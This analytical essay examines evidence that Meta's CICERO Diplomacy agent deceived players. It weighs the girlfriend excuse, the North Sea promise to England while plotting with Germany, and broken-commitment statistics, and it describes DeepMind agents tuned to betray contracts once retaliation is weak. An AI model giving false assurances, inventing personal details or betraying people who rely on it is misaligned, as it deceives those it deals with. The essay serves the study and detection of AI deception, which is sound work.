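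The team tested this filter in 127 situations. When the experts preferred one message to the other, they chose the accepted message 62% of the time. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the filter improved the messages modestly.

The two filters have different effects on messages about a planned attack. Suppose again that CICERO is about to attack Belgium, which France holds, and is writing to France.

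| Candidate message | Contradiction filter | Value filter |
|---|---|---|
| "I won't attack Belgium." | Probably rejects it, because it makes the attack look less likely | Probably keeps it, because France may leave Belgium undefended |
| "I'm attacking Belgium this turn." | Keeps it | Probably rejects it, because France may defend Belgium |
| "How are things going with Italy?" | Keeps it | Probably keeps it |

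Together, the filters discourage both lying about the attack and admitting to it, so a message that avoids the subject of Belgium has the best chance of passing both. Brown and colleagues defend this discretion by comparing it to Rock-Paper-Scissors, in which nobody should reveal that they are about to play Rock.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* treats the value filter as a way of concealing hostile plans. It classes CICERO as functionally deceptive, although it accepts that the designers were aiming for honesty. The filter can conceal a plan, but calling that deception is harder to justify if France only remains ignorant, like the friend who never sees the newspaper page about the earthquake. It is easier to justify if CICERO has already led France to expect peace and the filter then removes a message that would have corrected that expectation.

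The value filter also comes closer than any other part of CICERO to choosing words for their effect on someone's beliefs. It doesn't score a message higher just for creating a false belief, so a true message that persuades France to cooperate can score as well as a misleading one that persuades France to leave Belgium empty.

Goff's account in Vice suggests that concealment was less useful than the team had feared. He said that as CICERO became more truthful, it gave away its planned attacks more often, yet it performed better even when it announced them outright. He also said it "learned on its own" not to volunteer information, but usually answered specific questions honestly. The team had also built a filter to remove disclosures that would hurt its play, though to an experienced player the behavior may have looked self-taught.

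### Sincere for the moment

CICERO is designed to be sincere when it sends a message, so what it writes about its moves for the current turn should match its plan at that moment. The ratings suggest that its messages usually did, though not always.

Lewis's statement about backstabbing fits this aim better than the short quotation from it suggests. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*, he wrote that CICERO was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but that "sometimes it changes its mind...". With this caveat, the claim could be true even if CICERO broke every promise, as long as each promise matched its plan at the time. Goff similarly said in the Reddit session hosted by MetaAI_Official that CICERO only "lied" by accident, because it meant its messages when it sent them and then changed its plan.

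Park and colleagues set a stricter standard for an honest commitment. The player must mean it when making it and must then carry it out. CICERO's intents and contradiction filter address the first condition. Only the small bonus for consistency with the conversation supports the second, and CICERO will still break a commitment if an attack is worth slightly more than that bonus. Park and colleagues also argue that CICERO failed even the first condition in one game, but this claim depends on the disputed transcripts.

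A person who changes their mind can warn whoever is relying on them. *We need to talk about Cicero* compares two people who each let down a prospective flatmate. One has already signed for another flat but keeps pretending to look for one together. The other sincerely agrees to share, then gets a dream job in another town. The essay argues that even in the second case, it matters a great deal whether the person tells the flatmate at once or stays silent for weeks.

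CICERO has no rule that makes it announce a change of plan. A separate model, trained on when people send messages, determines whether it should write to a player, and that model does not take the intent as input. The team added two rules that make CICERO start conversations. It tries to write to every player at the start of each turn in the game's first two years. It also writes when its initial plan has it and the other player supporting each other or attacking a common enemy. Dropping an agreement doesn't trigger either rule, so CICERO may tell an ally about a new joint attack without mentioning that an old truce is over.

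Less planning goes into promises about later turns. The planner chooses only the current turn's action, and a model that imitates humans predicts the moves after that. Brown and colleagues explain that the future is too uncertain for careful planning to be worth the time. If CICERO writes "I'll support you into Munich next spring", the message may match the predicted moves in the intent, but the planner hasn't evaluated whether that support would be a good move. The promise is sincere only in the sense that a person in the same position might have made it.

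Intents also contain only the moves of CICERO and the player it is writing to. When CICERO reports what a third player has said or talks about its life outside the game, there is no plan for the message to match. The team blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", that tended to lead to invented personal details, but such a list can't cover everything.

Even for current moves, the plan could be slightly out of date. To keep up with the fast league games, the team ran each of CICERO's six conversations on a separate machine. A new message from Germany did not interrupt a message CICERO was already writing to England. CICERO also reused an intent for several messages if it had received nothing new. Two machines could therefore briefly work from different plans, and CICERO could send England a message just after Germany had given it a reason to change its plan.

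### Honest parts and a deceptive whole

The writer Gwern argued that a system can deceive people even if every part of it is honest. He compared honesty to security and reliability, which engineers can't guarantee for a whole system by checking each component separately. He suggested that CICERO might sincerely promise not to attack, then betray anyone who trusted the promise enough to leave themselves undefended. If certain honest statements tend to produce such opportunities, a program that estimates the value of its choices could come to favour those statements without ever planning a betrayal.

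CICERO could not have learned to deceive in quite the way an ordinary self-play program learns. Its self-play included no messages, because generating them would have taken too much computation. The language model learned to imitate people rather than to win, so it was never rewarded for a successful betrayal.

But CICERO also selects messages while it plays, and Gwern's argument is stronger here. Suppose CICERO and France both have armies on their border, and CICERO proposes that both withdraw. It plans to withdraw this turn, so the proposal is sincere. The value filter may favour the proposal because CICERO's position is worth more once France has left the border. The value estimates cover the rest of the game, so part of that gain may come from the chance to attack France later. On the next turn, the border is empty and the planner chooses to attack. CICERO's messages about its current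 moves were all true when it sent them, but France has still lost territory by believing them.

This would probably not count as deception under the traditional definition, because CICERO had no plan to attack when it made the proposal. The answer is less certain under Fallis and Lewis's definition, and would depend on whether France came to believe something false, such as that the border would stay peaceful, and whether CICERO's gain from that belief explained its choice of message.

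Meta released CICERO's code, so researchers could switch off the value filter and count how often neighbours then left a border open. They would need human players, because in Brown and colleagues' simulated games, bots that imitated people rewarded CICERO for sending more messages, and the content made no visible difference.

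## Lies and planned betrayal in CICERO's messages

Park and colleagues accuse CICERO of telling outright lies and of promising to protect a player it had already arranged to attack, both of which are worse than breaking an agreement. The first accusation rests mainly on a single exchange, in which CICERO claimed to have a girlfriend. The second rests mainly on another, in which it offered England help in the North Sea after proposing to Germany that one of them invade those waters.

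### The girlfriend on the phone

The system running CICERO once went down for ten minutes during a game. When CICERO came back, another player asked where it had been, and it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan, one of its developers, made the exchange public in 2022. Park and colleagues call the answer a "bald-faced lie" and suggest that it may have led the other player to trust CICERO more by making it seem like a human with a girlfriend.

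The answer was false, but a lie is usually defined as also contradicting what the speaker believes. Brown and colleagues list the inputs to CICERO's language model: the conversations, the board, past orders, the planned moves and a few details about the game and the player. One of those details was the number of seconds since the last message, which may have indicated the long silence. The model had no information about the cause of the silence, and none of the listed inputs identified CICERO as a computer program.

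People who play Diplomacy online often chat about their lives, their other games and problems with the website, and CICERO had learned to join in without any facts to draw on. If the team had already blocked the word "internet", CICERO could not have given the nearly true excuse that its internet connection had failed. Its message about a girlfriend was not blocked.

CICERO therefore had no true account of its absence to contradict, so its message was not a lie on either the usual definition or Sobel's. It was not quite an error either, because CICERO's language model was only producing a likely reply, whereas the car seller who misreads an odometer is trying to find out the mileage. Players who step away from a game sometimes say they were on the phone, and most of them are probably telling the truth, but CICERO copied the excuse without having been on the phone.

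The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to lead people away from it. This describes CICERO's answer well, except that Frankfurt's bullshitters want to give people a certain impression of themselves, while CICERO's language model learned only to predict what a player would write.

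The closest thing CICERO has to such a motive is the filter that discards messages likely to hurt its position. If the filter discarded answers that were more awkward and kept the excuse about the girlfriend, then the likely effect on the other player partly influenced what CICERO said. But the filter seldom acts and removes only the worst candidates, so it probably isn't why CICERO gave this excuse.

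Researchers could check this by asking CICERO the same question a few hundred times in the same position. If its excuse varied between being on the phone, cooking and walking the dog, it was making up a detail it lacked. It would be more worrying if CICERO favored reassuring excuses more strongly than human players do.

Goff's explanation, that CICERO meant its messages and later changed its plan, does not apply to this answer, because no plan changed and the answer was false when CICERO sent it. "Bullshit" describes the answer more accurately than "lie", but it still counts against a program that its makers called largely honest.

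### Game 438141

The charge of premeditation comes from a game in which CICERO played France. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the messages in this order:

1. CICERO proposes to Germany that one of them should invade the North Sea, which England holds.
2. Germany agrees to do it.
3. CICERO offers England an alliance and promises to "support the North Sea".
4. England happily accepts.
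5. CICERO writes to Germany, "Move to the North Sea, England thinks I'm supporting him."

The North Sea has no supply centre, but it borders six provinces that do: London, Edinburgh, Norway, Denmark, Holland and Belgium. Suppose England has one fleet there, and Germany attacks with one fleet supported by another unit. Germany has two units against one and takes the sea. If France supports the English fleet, the sides are equal and England stays. A false promise of support can therefore decide the battle, because it gives England less reason to bring up a second unit of its own.

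CICERO finished the game in first place, with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Park and colleagues say that its repeated deception helped it win. This is plausible, but one victory isn't enough to tell how much the deception contributed, because CICERO was also very good at tactics and nobody has replayed the position without the promise.

Their account covers the messages but not the orders that the players then submitted. The orders would show whether CICERO broke its promise, but not when it decided to, since a plan made at the start and a last-minute change of mind can lead to the same move. If France did support the English fleet, CICERO misled Germany instead.

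### Whether the plan came first

Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind cannot explain the promise, because CICERO allied itself with England only after planning with Germany to betray it. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. CICERO and Germany agreed on the attack before CICERO promised England support.
2. CICERO still planned to go along with the attack when it made the promise.
3. A promise that the speaker already plans to break is premeditated deception.
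4. CICERO's promise to England was therefore premeditated deception.

CICERO made its agreement with Germany before its promise to England, but the order of the messages does not show that it still planned to keep that agreement when it wrote to England. Nobody would ask for proof of this with a human player, because people usually hold on to a plan for more than a few minutes. Someone who plots with Germany, reassures England and then tells Germany that England has fallen for it almost certainly intended to betray England throughout.

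CICERO plans again after almost every message and has no separate store of long-term plans. An agreement with Germany affects later planning mainly because the words are still in the conversation, and Dinan said in MetaAI_Official's Reddit session that the models usually receive only a few turns' worth of messages. CICERO could therefore have planned to join the attack when it wrote to Germany, planned to support England when it wrote to England, and gone back to the attack after England replied.

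Some evidence suggests that talking changed CICERO's plans. Brown and colleagues compared the orders CICERO submitted in the league with the orders it would have given at the start of each turn, before anyone had sent a message. The submitted orders included more effective support between CICERO and other players. But this comparison does not show how often CICERO's plans reversed more than once within a turn.

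CICERO's return to the attack in the North Sea case is easy to explain. Once England had accepted the offer, the planner would expect England to rely on French support, which would make attacking England more valuable. CICERO could therefore have made the promise sincerely and broken it because England's acceptance created an opportunity.

It is harder to see why CICERO would have dropped the attack before writing to England. Germany had just agreed to CICERO's own proposal, which should have made the attack more promising. The planner might have rated letting Germany and England block each other more highly, but nothing in the published messages suggests this.

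Another possibility is that CICERO started writing its promise to England before it knew that Germany would attack. CICERO needed 10 to 30 seconds to write a message, and a reply from Germany would not have interrupted one it was writing to England, so this could have happened if Germany's agreement and CICERO's promise were only seconds apart.

CICERO may also have planned the attack all along while its language model wrote a promise that contradicted the plan. Brown and colleagues say that CICERO occasionally sent messages that "contradicted its plans". In testing, the filter for these messages missed about a third of them. A developer said in the MetaAI_Official session that the filter removes "the most egregious cases". A promise to support a fleet that CICERO was helping to attack should be one of those cases.

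However, the filter ignores drops in probability of 0.005 or less. An action includes an order for every unit, so any particular combination of orders can be improbable. If the model of human play gave CICERO's plan a probability of 0.004 before a message, no message could lower it by 0.005, and even one that flatly contradicted the plan would pass.

The training data could have encouraged this mistake. When CICERO wrote to England, its language model's input also included the messages between France and Germany. The model was trained on human games in which players plotted with one neighbour and then reassured another. Meta had relabelled those reassurances with peaceful plans, but the earlier messages still contained the plotting. The training data had few examples of players discussing a hostile plan with its victim, so when CICERO had such a plan, the model may have followed the familiar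 pattern of the conversation instead.

If this is what happened, the promise was premeditated in the sense that CICERO already had a plan to break it. But CICERO could have made the promise without any part of the system choosing it for being false.

Park and colleagues say CICERO built a fake alliance with a player "to trick that player into leaving themselves undefended". The explanation closest to their claim involves the value filter. CICERO's planner could have calculated that England would defend the sea less well after a promise of support, and the filter could then have discarded blander messages. If so, the advantage of misleading England would have affected CICERO's choice of words, and the program would have come close to deceiving England on purpose.

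The last message to Germany, which describes England's mistaken belief and tells Germany to move, is the most damaging part of the exchange. The language model could have learned the phrase from human plotters, so the message is weak evidence of what CICERO had planned several messages earlier. But the planner does calculate something that corresponds to it. Brown and colleagues explain that CICERO predicts each opponent's moves from its own conversation with that opponent, because England cannot know what France has told Germany. When CICERO plans an attack with Germany, it therefore expects England to act on whatever France has told England.

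By this point, it is difficult to read CICERO's conduct as innocent. It had England's acceptance in its records and was urging Germany to attack, and the published accounts of the game include no warning to England. Even if CICERO had meant its promise, it was now leaving England with a false belief and telling Germany about it. Noam Brown had told the MetaAI_Official session that CICERO might "strategically withhold details of its plans" from a player it decided to attack, but here it had also given that player a false assurance.

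### Plans that change with the listener

If CICERO's plan did change each time, its promise matched the plan it had when it sent the message, as Meta's design required, but this did not help England.

CICERO is like someone who agrees over breakfast to share a flat with Ann, sincerely agrees over lunch to share with Ben instead, and then tells Ann, "Take the big room, Ben thinks I'm living with him." This fits CICERO better than either person in the earlier flat-sharing comparison, the one who pretends or the one who gets a dream job. He may have meant each promise when he made it, but Ben would still feel deceived, even if he learned that his friend makes a new plan after every conversation.

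People who say they intend to do something imply that they will stick to it unless something important changes, such as getting a job in another town. In the North Sea case, the only change visible in the published messages between CICERO's promise and its message to Germany is that England believed the promise, which is a bad reason to drop it.

When CICERO wrote "I'll support you," the message was closer to a forecast of its own next move than to the commitment a person would mean by it, and CICERO could change that move after the next message. Its developers knew how often it replanned, yet they trained it to write in the language that people use for promises, so the person playing England could not tell a forecast from a commitment.

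This strongly supports the claim that CICERO misled England, but it weakens the charge of premeditation. If CICERO's plans lasted only until the next message, it could hardly have carried out a plot over several messages. Meta's defence has a similar problem, because Meta treats CICERO's momentary plans as real intentions when judging whether a promise was sincere, then excuses CICERO when those intentions disappear.

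### What a few transcripts can prove

Park told Courthouse News that Meta's claim of honesty had sounded "suspiciously rosy and overconfident". Park and colleagues checked the transcripts and reported "numerous examples" of deception that Meta's paper had left out. They did not say how many they found or how they chose the ones they published.

This matters because CICERO sent 5,277 messages in its 40 league games. If 5% of them had been untruthful, that would be about 264 messages. At the rough rate estimated earlier, one message per game that contradicted CICERO's plan, there would be about 40. Someone who searched those 40 for signs of a planned betrayal would probably find a message that strongly resembled one.

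The selected messages prove that CICERO could give a player a false assurance when it mattered. They also make "never intentionally backstab" look reckless as a description of a program whose filters miss a third of its contradictions. They do not show that CICERO was "an expert liar", which implies that it lied often or well.

Other researchers doubted that it did. Jonathan May told USC Viterbi that CICERO "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous", and Wongkamjan and colleagues also concluded that AI had difficulty with deception and persuasion. May added that CICERO does not react much to what other players say. If he is right, England's reply is less likely to have changed CICERO's plan.

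Park and colleagues' definition covers only systematic deception, so the small number of examples is a problem here too. Neither the one promise about the North Sea nor the one mention of an imaginary girlfriend establishes a pattern.

Meta's team selected its examples too. The paper in which Brown and colleagues introduced CICERO shows two successful conversations, one in which CICERO coordinates an attack and one in which it negotiates over territory. In both, the other player was a member of Meta's team. The paper says that CICERO "occasionally" contradicted its plans, but not how often this happened in the league. Readers of both papers have to judge a season of play from a few conversations that each side selected.

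In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared studies of AI "scheming", meaning the secret pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argued that both fields relied too heavily on anecdotes and were too quick to see human traits. An ape that makes an apt sign once may have understood something, or its trainer may have remembered the one good answer out of hundreds. CICERO's message about what England "thinks" is the same sort of evidence. It is striking because a person who wrote it would have to be scheming, but whether CICERO was scheming is the question in dispute.

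### Meta's reply and other reactions

When *Patterns* published the article in May 2024, Meta did not contest the claim about CICERO's deceptions, according to an AFP report in the Taipei Times (2024). The company called CICERO "purely a research project", said that its models could only play Diplomacy, and said it had no plans to use the research in its products.

The statement is a much weaker defence than the team had offered in December 2022, when it said that CICERO "does not intentionally lie". It is not an admission, though, because a press office may decide that an old research project isn't worth an argument, and the statement is mainly about whether the public should worry. The team also seems to have been able to say more. Goff told the MetaAI_Official session that "you could see" CICERO meant its messages when it sent them, which suggests that the developers could look at its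 plans alongside its words. Publishing the plan behind the promise to England would have answered the accusation directly.

Several outsiders objected to how people described the behaviour. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper suggesting AI systems are already skilled at deceiving*, Harin Sellahewa, a dean at the University of Buckingham, said the article raised serious concerns but questioned whether the systems had acted "intentionally". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, discussed the article on a podcast from the DAIR Institute. According to the episode's description, "AI deception" is human hype, and claims that AI systems learn to lie for their own ends belong in science fiction.

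Mitchell's scepticism counts against the idea that CICERO had secret ambitions of its own, but the person playing England received a false assurance whether or not CICERO intended to mislead anyone.

Simon Bain, the head of a data-analytics company, told Live Science that AI systems deceive people because their developers design and train them to do so. This does not fit CICERO well, since its developers tried to make its messages match its plans. Courthouse News wrote that if Park was right, it was unclear whether Meta had lied or CICERO had become dishonest on its own. It seems more likely that Meta's team tested whether messages matched CICERO's plans at the time it sent them, got a good result, and then called this "honest", a word that people use for something broader.

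### The records that would settle it

The most important record is the intent from which CICERO wrote its promise to England. If that intent included an order to support the English fleet, CICERO meant the promise when it sent it, and the charge of premeditation fails. Otherwise, CICERO promised something it was not planning to do, and the scores from its filters would help show why.

| Explanation | Planned order when CICERO made the promise | What the filters would show |
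|---|---|---|
| CICERO's plan changed twice | Support the English fleet | The promise fitted the plan |
| The language model contradicted the plan | No support for England | The contradiction filter missed the mismatch, and the value filter made no difference |
| CICERO favoured the promise because it would mislead England | No support for England | The value filter discarded less misleading messages |

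The exact times of the messages would show whether CICERO knew of Germany's agreement before it began writing to England, and the orders would show what France did in the end.

Meta released logs of CICERO's games along with its code. The logs include only conversations with players who agreed to publication, according to the documentation, *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus*. Any missing conversations could matter here, because a message from Russia or Italy might have given CICERO a reason to change its plan.

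*It Takes Two to Lie* collected the missing information for games between people by asking Diplomacy players to mark each message as truthful or not when they sent it, and asking recipients whether they believed it. CICERO's intents could serve much the same purpose as the senders' marks. They would be less complete, because they cover moves but not other claims, such as having a girlfriend, but CICERO could not change them afterwards.

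If Meta did not keep the intents, researchers could still load the position from Game 438141 into the released program, along with the messages sent before the promise. The planner samples possible moves at random, so they would need to run it many times. If it planned to support England in 90 runs out of 100, a later change of plan would be a believable explanation. If it did so in only two, Park and colleagues would have a much stronger case. Researchers could then change England's reply from an acceptance to "I don't believe you" and see whether CICERO's plan still included a German attack.

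## Broken promises and how often CICERO kept its word

Suppose France promises England that it will stay out of the English Channel and then sails into it. France may have planned the move all along, in which case the promise was a lie. It may have meant the promise, then changed its mind and told England in time to react. Or it may have changed its mind and said nothing. France's orders are the same in all three cases, and each breaks the commitment, but in the second case England is no longer left with a false belief.

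### Two agreements that CICERO dropped

Besides the promise about the North Sea, Park and colleagues describe two cases that they call betrayal. In one, from the same game (438141), CICERO was playing France and agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, which both players promise to keep their units out of. It then quickly proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England.

Here the agreement came before the plotting, so CICERO could have meant it and then changed its plan. CICERO had also only proposed an attack, and Germany might have refused. But its search for a partner against England counts against it, because England was still relying on the zone.

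In the other case, CICERO was playing Austria and had a non-aggression agreement with the person playing Russia, but attacked anyway. When the player asked why, CICERO answered that it had expected Russia to "take the guaranteed gains in Turkey and stab me".

Many players would accept that reason if it were true, because there is little point in keeping an agreement not to attack when the other side is about to break it. CICERO predicts its opponents' moves, so its planner may have expected a Russian attack. But the listed inputs to its language model don't include those earlier predictions, so the model probably wrote the explanation without any record of why the planner had attacked. Even if the explanation was accurate, it came after the attack, too late for Russia to act on it.

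An exchange like this also doesn't show who broke the agreement first. *On the Diplomacy AI*, an essay about CICERO, describes a recorded demonstration game in which one person played Russia against six bots. He had agreed with Austria that both would stay out of Galicia, a province on their border. One turn CICERO did not answer him, so he feared a betrayal and moved into Galicia himself. According to the essay, this move led to a war that nearly eliminated him, though Austria might have attacked anyway. It is unclear whether this is the game that Park and colleagues had in mind, but in either case it matters who attacked first, because a promise not to attack normally lapses when the other player attacks.

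### Keeping a promise or giving notice

Park and colleagues' standard requires a player to mean a commitment and then carry it out, which combines honesty with reliability. A player who writes to England, "Our deal is off, I need the Channel" before orders are due has broken a promise and may never be trusted by England again, but has not deceived England. Honesty therefore seems to require only that players give notice before breaking a promise, while keeping the promise is a separate obligation.

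The reason for the change matters too, and *We need to talk about Cicero* says it should be something disruptive that the person could not reasonably have foreseen. A border left empty by agreement hardly meets that standard.

In Diplomacy, a player warned of an attack can defend against it, so players who had to announce every attack on an ally would rarely betray one. But they could give a weaker warning, such as telling England "I can't promise anything about the Channel this turn". England would then know not to rely on the old agreement, but not where the attack would come.

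Human players often reveal a planned attack without meaning to. According to *On the Diplomacy AI*, they tend to write at length to players they want as allies and curtly to those they are about to attack, so a sudden silence is a sign of danger. CICERO can keep up detailed conversations with all six opponents, including the one it is about to attack. An ally watching for these signs may therefore get less warning from CICERO than from a person.

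According to the essay, a player who knows that CICERO does not mislead people on purpose can guard against broken promises by "checking in" every turn. An answer about the current turn is better evidence than a promise from the previous game year, though CICERO may still replan after answering.

### Counting broken commitments

Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to measure how often CICERO broke its word, which a few transcripts cannot show. They used the 24 games of which CICERO won 20. Humans filled two to four seats in each game, 69 in total, and CICERO filled the rest. Games usually lasted 14 turns, with ten minutes of negotiation per turn. The team recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 a game.

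Unlike the opponents in Meta's league, these players knew they were facing a bot. Before negotiating, they entered their planned moves. They then marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or false. The team collected 27,665 messages, of which CICERO sent 20,270 and people sent 7,395.

A program translated the messages into a structured list of the moves they described, and a second step compared the promised moves with the orders. If *a* is a move that a player promised and *A* is the set of orders that the player submitted, then

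BC(a, A) = 1 if a is not in A, and 0 otherwise.

A value of 1 means a promise was broken. Agreeing to another player's proposal counts as a promise, so if Germany accepts England's suggestion to move a fleet to Sweden but sends it to Norway instead, the value is 1.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged as broken commitments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
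| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% |
| People to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

By this measure, CICERO's messages to people contained broken commitments half as often as people's messages to each other. But players suspected a lie in 14.4% of the messages they received from CICERO and in only 7.1% of those from other people. Players agreed in 45% of survey responses that human players communicated transparently, but in only 17% that the AI players did.

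Recipients' suspicions were a poor guide to actual lies. People marked 45 of their messages to other people as lies, and recipients suspected 162 messages, but only five of those were among the 45. Picking 162 messages at random would have caught about three lies. The high figure for CICERO may therefore reflect distrust of a bot, or messages that contradicted each other, more than deliberate falsehoods.

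People also lied to CICERO more than to each other. They marked 273 of their messages to CICERO as lies (5.3%), compared with 45 of their messages to each other (2.0%). As shares of all the messages people sent, the figures are 3.7% and 0.6%, but these exaggerate the difference because people sent more than twice as many messages to CICERO as to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players lied to CICERO because they believed it would not hold a grudge.

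### What the count misses

The detector made many mistakes. Experts checked 4,792 messages and found 28 broken commitments. The detector flagged 39 messages, and 20 of those flags were correct, so its precision (the share of flags that were right) was 0.51 and its recall (the share of broken commitments it found) was 0.71.

If the detector made the same errors for everyone, the true rates would be a little over a quarter lower, and CICERO would still have broken its promises less often than people did. But the error rates may differ. The translating program sometimes invented a move when a player replied with only "Sure" or "Yes, I agree". If people gave such short replies more often than CICERO did, some of their apparent broken promises would be the detector's mistakes.

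CICERO's rate of flagged commitments per message is also lower partly because it sent more messages, about 205 per seat compared with about 107 for a person. Greetings and small talk lower that rate without making anyone more reliable. Per seat, CICERO had 1.3 flagged commitments and people had 1.4, so nearly all of the difference disappears. A person received about 0.2 flagged messages from each CICERO in the game and about 0.25 from each other human. Dividing broken promises by promises made would be fairer than counting per message or per seat.

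The detector checks for specific moves, but players often lie about relationships instead. In one game, CICERO, playing Turkey, suggested an alliance to the person playing Italy, who accepted on the condition that Turkey not build too many fleets. Italy was deceiving Turkey, but the acceptance included no move that the detector could compare with Italy's orders.

It also checks only the previous message for context. It detected a French player who agreed to keep Burgundy clear and then moved in, but missed a German player who agreed to demilitarise the border with France during a longer conversation and then entered the Ruhr. Such a count could also miss promises like CICERO's demilitarised zone with England and its non-aggression agreement with Russia.

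Even a perfect detector could not distinguish a lie from a change of mind, because the formula doesn't account for what the player planned when making the promise or whether the player later gave a warning. If Germany promises to enter Sweden, then tells England that it must defend Denmark instead, Germany still gets a 1.

Human players marked their own messages as truthful or as lies, which helps to fill this gap. Experts examined 1,611 messages from people and judged 16 deceptive, but the senders had marked only three of those 16 as lies. The French player who agreed to keep Burgundy clear had marked that message as truthful. Players may not always mark their messages honestly, but this suggests that many broken promises between people are sincere promises that someone later dropped, which is how Meta explains CICERO's conduct.

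In the same sample, senders marked 72 messages as lies that experts did not judge deceptive. Most deliberate lies seem to leave no obvious trace in the orders, so a player can lie often and still break few commitments. CICERO had no way to mark its own messages. The team logged its planned moves, but used them to measure persuasion and did not check each promise against the plan behind it. The study therefore cannot show how many of CICERO's 53 flagged messages to people were insincere when it sent them.

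The count does not suggest that CICERO broke promises unusually often. Per player, it seems to have been about as reliable as the people it faced. That is a modest standard in Diplomacy, well short of what most people would expect of an honest partner.

### Whether CICERO's words mattered

A promise can mislead someone only if they believe it, and Wongkamjan and colleagues found that people rarely acted on what CICERO told them. They counted a suggestion as persuasive when the recipient played the suggested move and had not planned to before the negotiation. Their detector for such cases had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72.

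Both CICERO and people tried to persuade someone in about 8% of their messages. People persuaded other people in 21.1% of their attempts and CICERO in 8.6%. CICERO persuaded people in 10.9% of its attempts and copies of itself in 7.0%. Players who know that a bot is in the game may ignore advice they would have taken from a stranger, so CICERO could have been more persuasive in Meta's anonymous league.

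The team also ran 180 games among seven copies of CICERO. In each game, only three copies could send messages. They used ordinary language in 60 games. In another 60, they could send only messages about moves. In the remaining 60, the system replaced their messages with random ones from old human games.

The content of the messages made little difference. Copies of CICERO limited to messages about moves finished with 0.2 more supply centres than copies sending random messages, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Copies using ordinary language did not do significantly better than those sending random messages either. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. Copies of CICERO were the least persuadable audience in the study, so the experiment may understate how much language helps against people.

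These results are a problem for both sides' explanations of why CICERO won. Meta's team credited honesty with part of its success, and Park and colleagues credited deception with helping it win Game 438141. *We need to talk about Cicero* goes further, arguing that because CICERO won so much, its mixture of honesty and deception must be close to the best one. If CICERO could win with almost any words, its victories are little evidence of whether that mixture was a good one.

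### When breaking agreements pays

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind studied agents that exchange formal contracts and no ordinary language. Under one set of rules, two agents can agree to peace, which forbids each from attacking the other's units or supply centres on the next turn. Under another, they can agree on the exact orders both will give. Agents that made and kept such contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as otherwise identical agents that could not communicate.

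The researchers then added agents that could break their contracts. A "simple deviator" agrees to a contract, then chooses its move as if the contract did not exist. A "conditional deviator" assumes that its partner will keep the contract, simulates the next turn on that basis and picks the move that does best. Conditional deviators won two to three times as often as the agents that kept their word.

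CICERO's planner resembles the conditional deviator because it predicts what an ally will do after their conversation and looks for a good move in response. Unlike the deviator, CICERO is also influenced by human habits, and people often keep their agreements.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. One kind of agent stops making deals with any player who has broken one. The other punishes the offender for the rest of the game by choosing moves that maximise

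Vᵢ − αVⱼ,

where Vᵢ is its own estimated chance of winning, Vⱼ is the offender's chance, and α sets how much it cares about punishment. The team used α = 1, so lowering the offender's chances by one percentage point was worth as much as raising its own by one. When most players punished in this way, conditional deviators won less often than the agents that kept their contracts.

A more patient deviator did better. This agent keeps every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one rises above one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate falls below another, then behaves as a conditional deviator. The researchers tuned the two thresholds over many games against six punishing agents. With peace contracts, the best version kept 99.8% of its agreements. When it broke one, it did so on turn 82 on average, in games that averaged 101 turns.

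The patient deviator won 53.1% of the games in which it broke an agreement. Most of that success cannot come from the betrayal, since the agent waits until it is in a strong position. Over all games, it won only 1.7% more often than the agents that punished it. Still, the result suggests that frequency alone is not enough to judge honesty, because a player can keep almost every promise and break only the few that benefit it most. To find out whether CICERO did this, researchers would need to examine when it broke promises and how much it gained.

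Punishment also puts the punisher at a disadvantage, so an agent may do better by leaving it to others. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of punishing agents was only close to an equilibrium. CICERO largely avoids this disadvantage, since *On the Diplomacy AI* reports that the bots sometimes threatened revenge but mostly did not carry it out. In Meta's league, opponents did not know which player was a machine, so they still had reason to fear retaliation. The players in the 2024 games knew that bots were present, and they told CICERO more lies.

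### Offers that are too good to be true

Punishment comes after a betrayal, whereas a player would prefer to recognise a bad offer before accepting it. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used CICERO's own estimates of future scores to look for such offers. Suppose player *j* asks player *i* to play â_i and promises to play â_j in return. Without the proposal, *i* would play a_i, and *j* may secretly prefer a_j. Writing u_i and u_j for the two players' expected scores, the method calculates three quantities:

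- **Bait:** u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(a_i, â_j), the gain that *i* can expect from accepting if *j* keeps the promise.
- **Switch:** u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(â_i, a_j), the amount that *i* loses if *j* breaks it.
- **Edge:** u_j(â_i, a_j) − u_j(a_i, a_j), the amount that *j* gains when *i* accepts and *j* follows the secret plan.

Suppose France expects a score of 0.15 if it ignores Italy's offer, 0.20 if it accepts and Italy keeps its word, and 0.08 if it accepts and Italy breaks it. The bait is 0.05 and the switch is 0.12. If Italy's score rises from 0.18 to 0.25 when France falls for the offer, the edge is 0.07. A small neural network combines these numbers with the text of the message and classifies the proposal as deceptive or not.

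The team tested it on 1,000 messages between people, including 80 that the senders had marked as lies. It flagged 20 messages and was right about 19, for a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.24. When the team asked Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, to judge the messages directly, it flagged 45.5% of them, and fewer than one in ten of those flags were correct. Llama tended to treat any difference between a proposal and CICERO's predicted orders as a sign of deception, although Diplomacy players usually have several reasonable moves.

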